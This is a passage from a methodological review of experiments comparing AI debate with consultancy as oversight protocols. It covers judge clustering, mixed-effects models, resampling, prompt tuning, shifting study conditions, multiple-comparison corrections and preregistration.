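When every judge works under both protocols, a generally good judge raises accuracy in both, and this cancels when we subtract one from the other. What doesn't cancel is variation in how much each judge gains from debate. With *J* judges who each give *m* verdicts under each protocol:

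variance of the gap = *g*²/*J* + (*v*<sub>D</sub> + *v*<sub>C</sub>)/(*Jm*)

Here *g* is the standard deviation of the true gap across judges, and *v*<sub>D</sub> and *v*<sub>C</sub> are the variances of a single judge's verdicts in debate and consultancy. More verdicts per judge shrink the second term, but only more judges can shrink the first.

The table applies this to accuracies of 88% and 78%, with 238 verdicts per protocol and *r* = 0.1 within each protocol. It does not account for clustering by question.

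| Design | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|
| A new judge for every verdict (476 judges) | 3.4 points |
| The same 21 judges under both protocols, skill carries over fully | 3.3 points |
| The same 21 judges, skill in the two protocols has a correlation of 0.5 | 4.2 points |
| 21 judges for debate and 21 others for consultancy | 4.9 points |

Using the same judges therefore removes most of the loss if people who are good at judging debates are equally good at judging consultancies. If they aren't, more of the loss remains.

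In the study by Khan and colleagues, debate beat consultancy with *p* = 0.001 when judges read finished transcripts and with *p* = 0.048 when they could ask questions. A standard error just 1% larger would push the second *p*-value above 0.05.

### A model with a term for each judge

Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their sessions were not independent, and checked their main result with a **mixed-effects model**. It estimates the probability that judge *j* is right in setting *s* (such as human debate or GPT-4 consultancy):

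P(correct) = σ(β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1*s*</sub> + *u*<sub>0*j*</sub> + *u*<sub>1*sj*</sub>)

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) turns any number into a probability.

- β<sub>0</sub> is the starting level, for a typical judge in human debate. The estimate is 1.8, which corresponds to 86% accuracy.
- β<sub>1*s*</sub> is the shift for another setting. For human consultancy it is −0.7, which gives 1.1, or 75%. The odds of a correct verdict are about half as high as in debate.
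- *u*<sub>0*j*</sub> is the judge's general skill. The model assumes that it follows a bell curve around zero, with an estimated variance of 0.2. In debate, a judge one standard deviation below average would be right 79% of the time, and one above average 90%.
- *u*<sub>1*sj*</sub> is the judge's extra skill or weakness in a particular setting. Its variance is fixed at zero for human debate, the reference setting, and estimated at 0.3 for human consultancy.

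The first two terms are "fixed effects", which the model estimates one by one. The last two are "random effects", for which it estimates how much judges vary.

The last term measures how much the benefit of debate over consultancy varies between judges. Its standard deviation is about 0.55, so among judges of average general skill, the benefit ranges from about 2 points for those one standard deviation above average at consultancy to about 22 points for those one standard deviation below. About one judge in ten would do better with consultancy. These variances are rough estimates because they come from fewer than 20 judges.

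With judges included in the model, the difference between human debate and human consultancy was still significant, but only just (*p* = 0.0487, compared with 0.04 in the simple test).

The fixed effects describe a typical judge, whose accuracy can differ from the average over all judges. For GPT-4 consultancy the shift is 0.0, which gives a typical judge 86% accuracy, but judges were right in only 80% of those sessions. The two figures differ because judges' skill at this task varies, with a variance of 2.8. A judge one standard deviation below average would be right about half the time and a judge one standard deviation above average 97% of the time. Averaged over all judges, accuracy would be about 77%.

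### What the model leaves out

The model has no term for the story, the question, the debaters or the date. Michael and colleagues checked stories and questions separately by comparing the variance of all verdicts in a setting with the average variance among verdicts on the same story or question. If some stories were much harder than others, verdicts on the same story would vary less than verdicts overall. In human debates, the variance was 0.13 overall and averaged 0.15 within stories and within questions, so they saw no clear sign that either strongly determined the result.

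This check was too weak to rule out a correlation large enough to matter. There were about 1.45 human debates per question, so at most 48 questions had more than one. A correlation of 0.1 would lower the variance within questions from about 0.13 to 0.12, but with 48 pairs of verdicts, chance alone would typically move the estimate by 0.03. The measured variance within questions was higher than the overall variance, which suggests that the estimate is mostly noise.

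When clusters are small, correlation within them also adds little to the standard error. There were about 2.9 human debates and 1.9 human consultancies per story. If verdicts on the same story had a correlation of 0.1, and the two protocols used different stories, the standard error of the gap would rise by only about 6%, but that would be enough to move *p* from 0.0487 to about 0.06.

Debaters may matter more than stories, because the same few people wrote many of the arguments and a consultant who lies well can fool several judges. Separate random effects for the honest and dishonest speakers would account for this, but a study with 19 participants and 250 human sessions has little data to estimate so many terms.

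### Pairing and resampling

Carro and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare judges' answers before and after a debate. This is a **paired test** that counts only the judges who changed their answers. If *b* judges switch to the right answer and *c* switch to the wrong one, the test statistic is (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Their percentages for human debate are consistent with 38 of 92 judges being correct before the debate and 53 after, a net gain of 15. If 20 judges had switched to the correct answer and 5 had switched away from it, the statistic would be 9.0. If 35 had switched to it and 20 away, the net gain would be the same but the statistic would be 4.1, which is barely significant. The test is valid only if each judge's pair of verdicts is independent of the other judges' pairs. Some judges discussed a debate in the same room,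 so for them Carro and colleagues used a version of the test that treats the room as the unit.

Elasky and colleagues used a **paired bootstrap**. They resampled whole tasks 10,000 times, recalculated debate's lead over consultancy each time, and took the middle 95% of these leads as the interval. All of a task's verdicts stay together in the resampling, so a task with two verdicts, as in their test with two consultants, isn't counted as two tasks.

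Debate had a small lead with the stronger Qwen judge. Because both protocols used the same solutions, their results could be paired, which gave a narrow interval for the lead (0.008 to 0.058). If each protocol had used different tasks, the protocols' separate intervals imply that the interval for the lead would have run from about −0.008 to 0.074, and the lead would not have been significant.

**Clustered standard errors** reach a similar result with a formula. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends them for model evaluations in which several questions share a passage. For an average *x̄* of *n* verdicts:

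standard error = (1/*n*) × √(sum over clusters of (sum of *x* − *x̄* within the cluster)²)

The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them. Suppose accuracy is 80% and all five verdicts on one question are wrong. Each deviates by −0.8, so the cluster contributes (−4)², or 16. If the same five verdicts were treated as independent, they would contribute 5 × (−0.8)², or 3.2. When verdicts in a cluster don't resemble each other, the deviations partly cancel and the formula gives roughly the ordinary standard error.

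In a study like Khan's, each verdict shares a judge with some verdicts and a question with others, and clustering by only one ignores the correlation due to the other. To account for both, the analyst can add the variance clustered by judge to the variance clustered by question, then subtract the unclustered variance, which the sum counts twice. A mixed-effects model with one random effect for judges and another for questions can also account for both.

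### When there are only ten clusters

These methods estimate uncertainty from the differences between clusters, so they need a fair number of clusters. The study by Carro and colleagues had only ten general topics. Statements on one topic share a background fact, so a judge who learns that fusion reactors exist can answer several of them.

The researchers allowed for this in the group that answered about a different statement from the one debated. They used a bootstrap that drew whole topics, which gave a 95% interval of 49% to 67% for accuracy. The percentages are consistent with 89 judges, and treating their verdicts as independent would give an interval of 48% to 69%. Allowing for clustering normally widens an interval, but here the interval became slightly narrower. Verdicts within a topic may have been no more alike than verdicts on different topics. The difference could also easily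 be chance, because a standard error based on ten topics is itself uncertain by about a quarter.

The bootstrap also tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are few clusters. With ten clusters, it understates the standard error by about 5% on average, and the usual multiplier of 1.96 should be 2.26. Correcting both would widen the interval by about a fifth, to roughly 47–69%.

Carro and colleagues tested their main result, the rise in accuracy after a debate, with the ordinary McNemar test, which treats judges who shared a topic as independent. About nine judges shared each topic. If their changes in accuracy had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would be about 35% larger, and the rise would no longer be significant.

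A simple alternative is to average the changes within each topic and analyse the ten averages. The analyst can randomly flip the signs of these averages to see how often chance would produce a result at least as large. Ten topics allow 1,024 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided *p* is 0.002. With five topics, it would be 0.06, so no result could be significant at the 5% level.

### One model is one judge

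If one model judges all 1,000 transcripts in an experiment, the data contain no variation between judges. Resampling the tasks can therefore estimate how the result would change with other tasks, but not with another judge.

In the programming debates studied by Elasky and colleagues, the gain from debate depended heavily on the judge. With the smaller Qwen judge, the interval for the gain ran from 0.105 to 0.178. With the larger judge and the same transcripts, the gain was 0.033, far below that interval. The interval was a fair estimate for the smaller judge, but it did not account for differences between judges.

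Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 decisions by model judges, but these came from only eight models. Without any assigned belief, the five proprietary models moved in different directions after debate:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | +5.6 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 points |
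| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | −1.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 points |

A study that used only GPT-5.2 would have reported a significant benefit (*p* = 0.044), and one that used only Claude Sonnet 4 would have reported a decline. If we treat the five models as a sample of possible judges, the average change is almost exactly zero, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +6 points. This estimate is rough, because the models weren't a random sample and models from one company may share weaknesses.

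A developer who plans to use only one judge may not need to generalise to others, and can rely on an interval for that judge. But a claim that debate helps "weaker models" in general requires testing a sample of them.

### The same judges or different ones

In a within-judge design, each judge works under every protocol. Khan and colleagues assigned questions using a Latin square, which rotates the protocols so that one judge sees a question as a debate and another sees it as a consultancy. Differences between judges and between questions then mostly cancel out.

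The main risk is that judges learn as they go. Khan's team randomised the order of questions and, after training, stopped telling judges the correct answers. Michael and colleagues instead revealed the answer after every session and discussed mistakes in regular meetings, because they wanted to know how well debate works with practised judges. But when those meetings began, the participants were already experienced with human debates and still learning to judge consultancies. A random effect for each judge controls for who gave a verdict but not for how much practice they had.

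Judges can also use the experiment's design to guess which consultants are honest. If exactly half of a judge's consultants were honest, a judge who had believed the first several would have reason to doubt the rest. Khan and colleagues therefore randomised each consultant separately, which meant that some judges would meet more honest consultants than others. To correct for this, they calculated each judge's accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants, then averaged the two with equal weight.

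In both studies, no judge saw the same story twice, so that one debate couldn't give away the answer to another. Michael and colleagues still used each story efficiently by having two or three people read it and argue about several questions, then dividing those questions among the other participants to judge.

Carro and colleagues used a between-judge design, in which each participant judged only one debate or consultancy. Judges therefore couldn't learn from earlier sessions, and the design removes clustering by judge, except in the group discussions. But the groups may differ by chance, as the debate and consultancy groups did here before their sessions began.

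The training judges need often determines how many verdicts a study collects from each one. Khan's judges each answered 24 practice questions and 24 selection questions and completed one to two hours of calibration training, all before the experiments began. That preparation is reasonable for someone who will give dozens of verdicts but far too much for someone who will give one. Between-judge studies are therefore practical mainly with untrained participants, whose accuracy may not represent that of professional supervisors.

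### Pooled verdicts and juries

Several verdicts on one question add little to a study's precision, but they can make the final answer more accurate. Khan and colleagues had four to eight verdicts for each question under each protocol and tried several ways of combining them. The best methods added up the judges' confidence in each answer and chose the answer with the higher total. Debate accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Consultancy also improved but remained less accurate.

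If five judges were each right 88% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, a majority vote would be right 98.6% of the time. The observed figures are close to this, which suggests that the judges' mistakes were largely unrelated. But each judge had read a different transcript, so pooling also averaged out the debaters' mistakes, and the researchers could not tell which effect mattered more. They also compared the methods on the same 47 questions, so the best method's score may be partly due to luck. An accuracy of 98% means about 46 of the 47 answers were correct, with a 95% interval from 89% to nearly 100%.

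Repeated votes from one model helped much less. When GPT-4-Turbo judged each debate several times with some randomness in its output, a majority of three votes raised accuracy by 4 points, and more votes brought no further gain. The reported 19% reduction in errors implies that the model's accuracy was about 79% without voting. A majority vote among three independent judges with that accuracy would have gained about 10 points. In consultancy, voting slightly lowered the model's accuracy.

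Carro and colleagues tested juries directly. When people's verdicts were combined by simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (*p* = 0.028 for both). Both gains are almost 20 points, compared with about 14 for individuals, whose accuracy rose from about 47% to 61%. Voting exaggerates the change because a majority vote moves accuracy away from 50% in whichever direction the individuals lean. With groups of three independent voters, the individual gain alone would raise majority accuracy from about 46% to 66%. After the debate, the real juries were only about 1 to 4 points more accurate than individuals.

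Discussion did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after they had talked it over. Requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% among panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs. Expanding panels from three to seven judges did not significantly improve final accuracy under any protocol tested at both sizes.

After discussion, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% for panels of seven judges drawn from five models, but fell slightly for panels of seven Claude judges. This fits the idea that copies of one model share their mistakes. But the mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so Carro and colleagues could not attribute the improvement to the mix of models alone.

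## Tuning, changing conditions and many comparisons

Researchers usually revise a debate experiment while running it. They rewrite prompts, replace models, drop judges and add protocols, then decide afterwards which comparisons to report. Any of these choices can widen or narrow the protocol gap, even when nobody intends it.

### Pilots and fresh questions

Khan and colleagues ran seven pilots with human judges over five weeks and changed something in almost every one. They then ran a final test on 47 questions that the judges had not seen.

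| Experiment | Start (2023) | Questions | Verdicts | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot 1 | 9 November | 32 | 567 | First trial, with GPT-4 and one draft per argument |
| Pilot 2 | 15 November | 16 | 152 | GPT-4-Turbo, best of four drafts |
| Pilot 3 | 16 November | 16 | 170 | New prompt to make debaters clash more |
| Pilot 4 | 24 November | 16 | 336 | Debaters revise after criticism; no consultancies |
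| Pilot 5 | 30 November | 32 | 578 | Short arguments against long ones; new prompts |
| Pilot 6 | 7 December | 16 | 318 | Matched transcript lengths; new debater prompt |
| Pilot 7 | 12 December | 16 | 241 | Judges ask questions; new consultant prompt |
| Final test | 20 December | 47 | 953 | Best of sixteen drafts for every speaker |

Testing the chosen version of an experiment on new questions guards against a result inflated by luck. Suppose seven versions all have a true gap of 10 points, and each is tested with 150 verdicts per protocol. Chance moves each measured gap by about 4 points, so the largest of the seven will be about 16 points on average. If the researchers rerun that version on new questions, the gap will average 10 points. Luck probably played little part in this study, because debate beat consultancy in every pilot that compared them.

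Testing on new questions doesn't correct for uneven tuning. If a team works on its debate prompts for a month and its consultancy prompts for a day, the final test will still compare heavily tuned debate with barely tuned consultancy. Two of the pilots introduced prompts specifically for debaters, and one introduced a prompt specifically for consultants.

However, uneven tuning doesn't always favour debate. In the same study, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Extra work on either the debaters or the consultants would therefore have widened debate's lead over consultancy, so neglecting the consultants probably helped consultancy's score.

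The final questions also came from the same collection of stories and passed the same filters as the pilot questions, so the test can't show whether the tuned prompts would work on other material. Each judge had already given about 110 pilot verdicts by the final test, so the judges weren't new to the task.

### What to tune for

Concessions inflate judge accuracy, which is one reason Khan and colleagues advise tuning debaters for persuasiveness instead. Accuracy can also stay the same when a consultant becomes more persuasive. Suppose a consultant convinces the judge in 90% of honest sessions and 30% of dishonest ones, and a new prompt raises these figures to 95% and 35%. The consultant's win rate rises from 60% to 65%, but judge accuracy stays at 80% because the gain in honest sessions offsets the loss in dishonest ones. Khan and colleagues therefore tuned consultants by win rate.

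A further reason is that judge accuracy is the result the team will report, so keeping whichever debate prompt gives the highest accuracy biases the study toward the team's own conclusion.

Prompts tuned to make debaters more persuasive can also overfit to one model. Khan and colleagues first tuned their prompts on Claude 2 and found that some improvements didn't carry over to GPT-4, so they began tuning on both models. Giving debaters a private space to plan their arguments raised the ratings of both Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Telling debaters how the judge would assess them helped Claude 2.1 slightly but didn't help GPT-4-Turbo.

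They tuned the model judge as well. To check whether quotation verification affected its decisions, they relabelled one side's quotations as unverified in finished debates. With the early prompts, this made almost no difference to accuracy, so the judge was ignoring the labels. After they rewrote the instructions, the judge gave less weight to whichever side had unverified quotations. This check is useful because it tests a specific behaviour the judge needs, without using the gap between protocols as the tuning target.

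### Selecting the judges

Khan and colleagues trained 30 human judges and kept 21. They used the answers to the 24 selection questions to remove everyone who was in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges or whose written explanations the researchers rated as low quality.

They avoided selecting judges by accuracy because a real supervisor wouldn't have the correct answers to hard questions. Selecting by accuracy would have produced a similar group, though. When the researchers checked afterwards, judges who agreed with the others also tended to be accurate.

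Because selection and testing used different questions, a judge who was merely lucky during selection had no advantage in the final test. But the judges who reached 88% accuracy in debate were selected and trained, and an unselected group would probably score lower.

The effect on the protocol gap is harder to predict. If consultants argued for randomly chosen answers during selection, as they did in the main experiments, a judge who believed every consultant would often have disagreed with judges who heard the opposite case. Selecting for agreement would tend to remove such judges, which would raise accuracy in consultancy and narrow the gap. Removing people who couldn't follow a debate would widen the gap. The researchers would have had to keep testing some of the rejected judges to find out which effect was larger.

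### Changing the judge's prompt

Elasky and colleagues originally gave their model judges four special instructions for programming problems:

- Work through an example before reaching a verdict.
- Treat the proposer's defence as biased.
- Reject a solution only after finding a specific input on which it fails.
- Lean towards "correct" when in doubt.

While reading transcripts, the researchers noticed that the judge sometimes rejected a solution that both debaters correctly supported, after inventing a counterexample that often contained an arithmetic mistake. They removed all four instructions and had the judge assess the same transcripts again.

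The change was meant to fix a problem in debate, but it mainly helped consultancy. The table shows macro-F1 for debates and consultancies by Qwen3.5-122B, including a repeat with a stronger judge.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
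| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points (not significant) |

About half of the original 14-point lead therefore came from a prompt that made the smaller judge worse at consultancy. The researchers think the prompt's sceptical instructions led this judge to overrule proposers who were right. The instructions made little difference when a critic was present.

The 7.3-point lead falls outside the 95% interval for the original lead (10.5 to 17.8 points). That interval accounts for variation between programming problems but not between reasonable prompts, just as an interval from a single judge model does not account for variation between judges.

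The researchers prefer the 7.3-point estimate, but even that is based on only one alternative prompt, which they tested on the same problems whose transcripts had led them to try it. The smaller figure is more credible because the researchers weren't looking for a prompt that would shrink debate's lead.

Simplifying a prompt can lower scores. With gpt-oss-20B as judge, removing the instructions lowered debate's score from 0.787 to 0.732 and consultancy's from 0.777 to 0.753, although the fall in consultancy was not significant. This was partly a formatting problem. The software could read over 99% of debate verdicts with the longer prompt but only 87% without the instructions, which had apparently helped this model format its answers. Researchers could reduce these problems by writing several prompts in advance, choosing the best one for each protocol on practice questions, and reporting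 the gap between protocols for every prompt.

### Conditions that change partway through

Michael and colleagues collected sessions from February to August 2023. They started with human debates, introduced consultancy in June, and added AI debaters partway through. They acknowledge that this left the comparison between debate and consultancy imperfectly controlled, because the first four months of debates had no concurrent consultancies.

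Practice could push the gap in either direction:

- If judges became generally better at spotting lies, the early debates would lower debate's average, while every consultancy would have a more experienced judge. The measured gap would be too small.
- If judges mainly learned skills specific to debate, they would have been well practised at debates but new to consultancy. The gap would be too large.
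- If speakers became better liars, consultancies would have had more skilled liars than the early debates did. This would also make the gap too large.

Everyone probably learned over time, because they saw the correct answer after each session. Turnover among judges can have similar effects. Consultancy's results would be better if weaker judges left before June and worse if they joined after June.

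The possible error is large compared with the 10-point gap. Suppose half the debates took place before June, and judges were right in 80% of those and 88% of the later ones. The average would be 84%, as reported, but the gap between debates and consultancies held in the same months would be 14 points. If judges were instead right in 88% of the earlier debates and 80% of the later ones, that gap would be 6 points.

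Concurrent randomisation would fix most of this. For each new session, the researchers would randomly choose debate or consultancy, so that both protocols had similar people with similar amounts of general experience. When they added a new protocol, they would compare it only with sessions held from then on. Randomisation wouldn't remove the effect of having practised one protocol for longer, so judges would also need training in the new protocol first.

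Conditions can also differ in studies where each person takes part only once. Carro and colleagues adjusted participants' pay during the study, and it averaged £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for the main debate group. People who expected better pay may have read more carefully, although average hourly pay also rises when people finish faster.

They recruited about 690 people and kept 507. They removed some for failing an attention check or finishing too quickly, and others at random to balance the judges' general beliefs. The attention check came after the debate or consultancy, so if one protocol was more tiring, the check could have excluded different kinds of participants from each. Reporting exclusions separately for each protocol would help readers judge this risk.

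Timing matters less with models if the version stays fixed. Khan and colleagues ran their main model-judged debates on 10 January 2024 and the consultancies on 26 January, but they used a date-stamped version of GPT-4-Turbo.

### Thirty tests and the Holm correction

If there is no real difference, a test at the usual 5% threshold has a 5% chance of a false positive. With 30 independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one is

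1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup> = 79%

On average, 1.5 of the 30 tests would appear significant. Tests that share verdicts tend to succeed or fail together, so the 79% figure is usually too high, but the average is still 1.5.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 30 tests, each *p*-value must be below 0.0017. The **Holm correction** gives the same protection but finds more real effects. The analyst sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/*m*, the second with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. The threshold can rise after each significant result because fewer hypotheses remain that could produce a false positive.

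Elasky and colleagues report about 30 comparisons. They divide these into separate exploratory groups and don't correct across the groups, but they do show what Holm does to their five main results:

| Pairing | *p* | Holm threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | below 0.001 | 0.010 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | below 0.001 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 0.003 | 0.0167 | Yes |
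| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.234 | 0.025 | No |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.930 | Not reached | No |

Treating the five main comparisons as one group is reasonable because they all address the paper's central question. A stricter reader might correct for all 30 comparisons. The Opus result would then fail the Bonferroni threshold and be borderline under Holm, where the threshold for each result depends on how many other comparisons had smaller *p*-values.

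Neither correction accounts for trying several explanations of a result. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge. A random ranking of the five pairings would put the three that benefited on top one time in ten. The researchers also considered the judge's general ability and how much better the critic was at checking solutions than at producing them, but neither predicted which pairings benefited. With three unrelated explanations, the chance that at least one would fit perfectly by luck is 27%.

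### How the correction depends on the grouping

Carro and colleagues applied the Holm correction both within and across protocols. In their main group of human judges, the reported percentages imply that 19 people switched to the right answer after the debate and 4 switched away from it. An exact McNemar test gives *p* = 0.003 before correction. The corrected value is 0.028, so the result remains significant after a fairly severe adjustment.

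The correction changed the conclusion for the group whose members read a debate individually before discussing it together. After reading the debate, 21 people switched to the right answer and 7 switched away from it. The *p*-value is about 0.013 uncorrected and 0.118 corrected.

A third group also began by reading a debate alone, and later discussed the question with two AI models. Up to that discussion, all three groups provided a test of much the same thing, so the correction set a stricter threshold for significance because the study had split one question into three tests. Across the three groups, 58 people switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it (*p* = 0.0003). This supports the claim that reading a debate made people more accurate, but the combined test is most convincing if the researchers plan it before seeing the data.

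The paper labels some of its other *p*-values as uncorrected. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 88.9% to 96.5% when the researchers had instructed the model to hold a true general belief (*p* = 0.035), and fell from 14.7% to 5.6% when the assigned belief was false (*p* = 0.032). If we apply the Holm correction to the six uncorrected results in that comparison, neither change is significant.

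### Preregistration and released data

A **preregistration** is a dated plan that researchers file before they collect data. For a debate experiment, it would specify the prompts, the main comparison, the rules for excluding judges, the number of verdicts and which tests to correct together for multiple comparisons. Researchers could still explore the data, but readers would know which results came from the original plan. Carro and colleagues did a power calculation in advance, but it addressed only one of these choices, the sample size. A preregistration works best after the pilots, when researchers know which version they want to test.

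Released data lets other people check choices that the researchers didn't plan in advance. All four studies discussed in this section have public releases:

- Michael and colleagues released their debate data and the code for their debate platform.
- Khan and colleagues released their code, and their paper includes the win rates from every tournament match.
- Elasky and colleagues released their prompts and saved model outputs, with scripts that rebuild their tables.
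- Carro and colleagues released the data and code for all their experiments.

Researchers can test a new judge or another prompt on saved transcripts without generating new debates, as Elasky and colleagues did with their own. A useful reanalysis of the human study by Michael and colleagues would compare consultancies only with debates from June onwards, provided the records include dates.

Khan and colleagues reused the human debates from that study to train model judges. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo on the correct answers improved its accuracy, but training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning lowered it. They first removed the human judge's final message from each transcript, because it often revealed which answer the judge favoured. Anyone who gives old interactive debates to a new judge needs to do the same, or the new judge may copy the old one.
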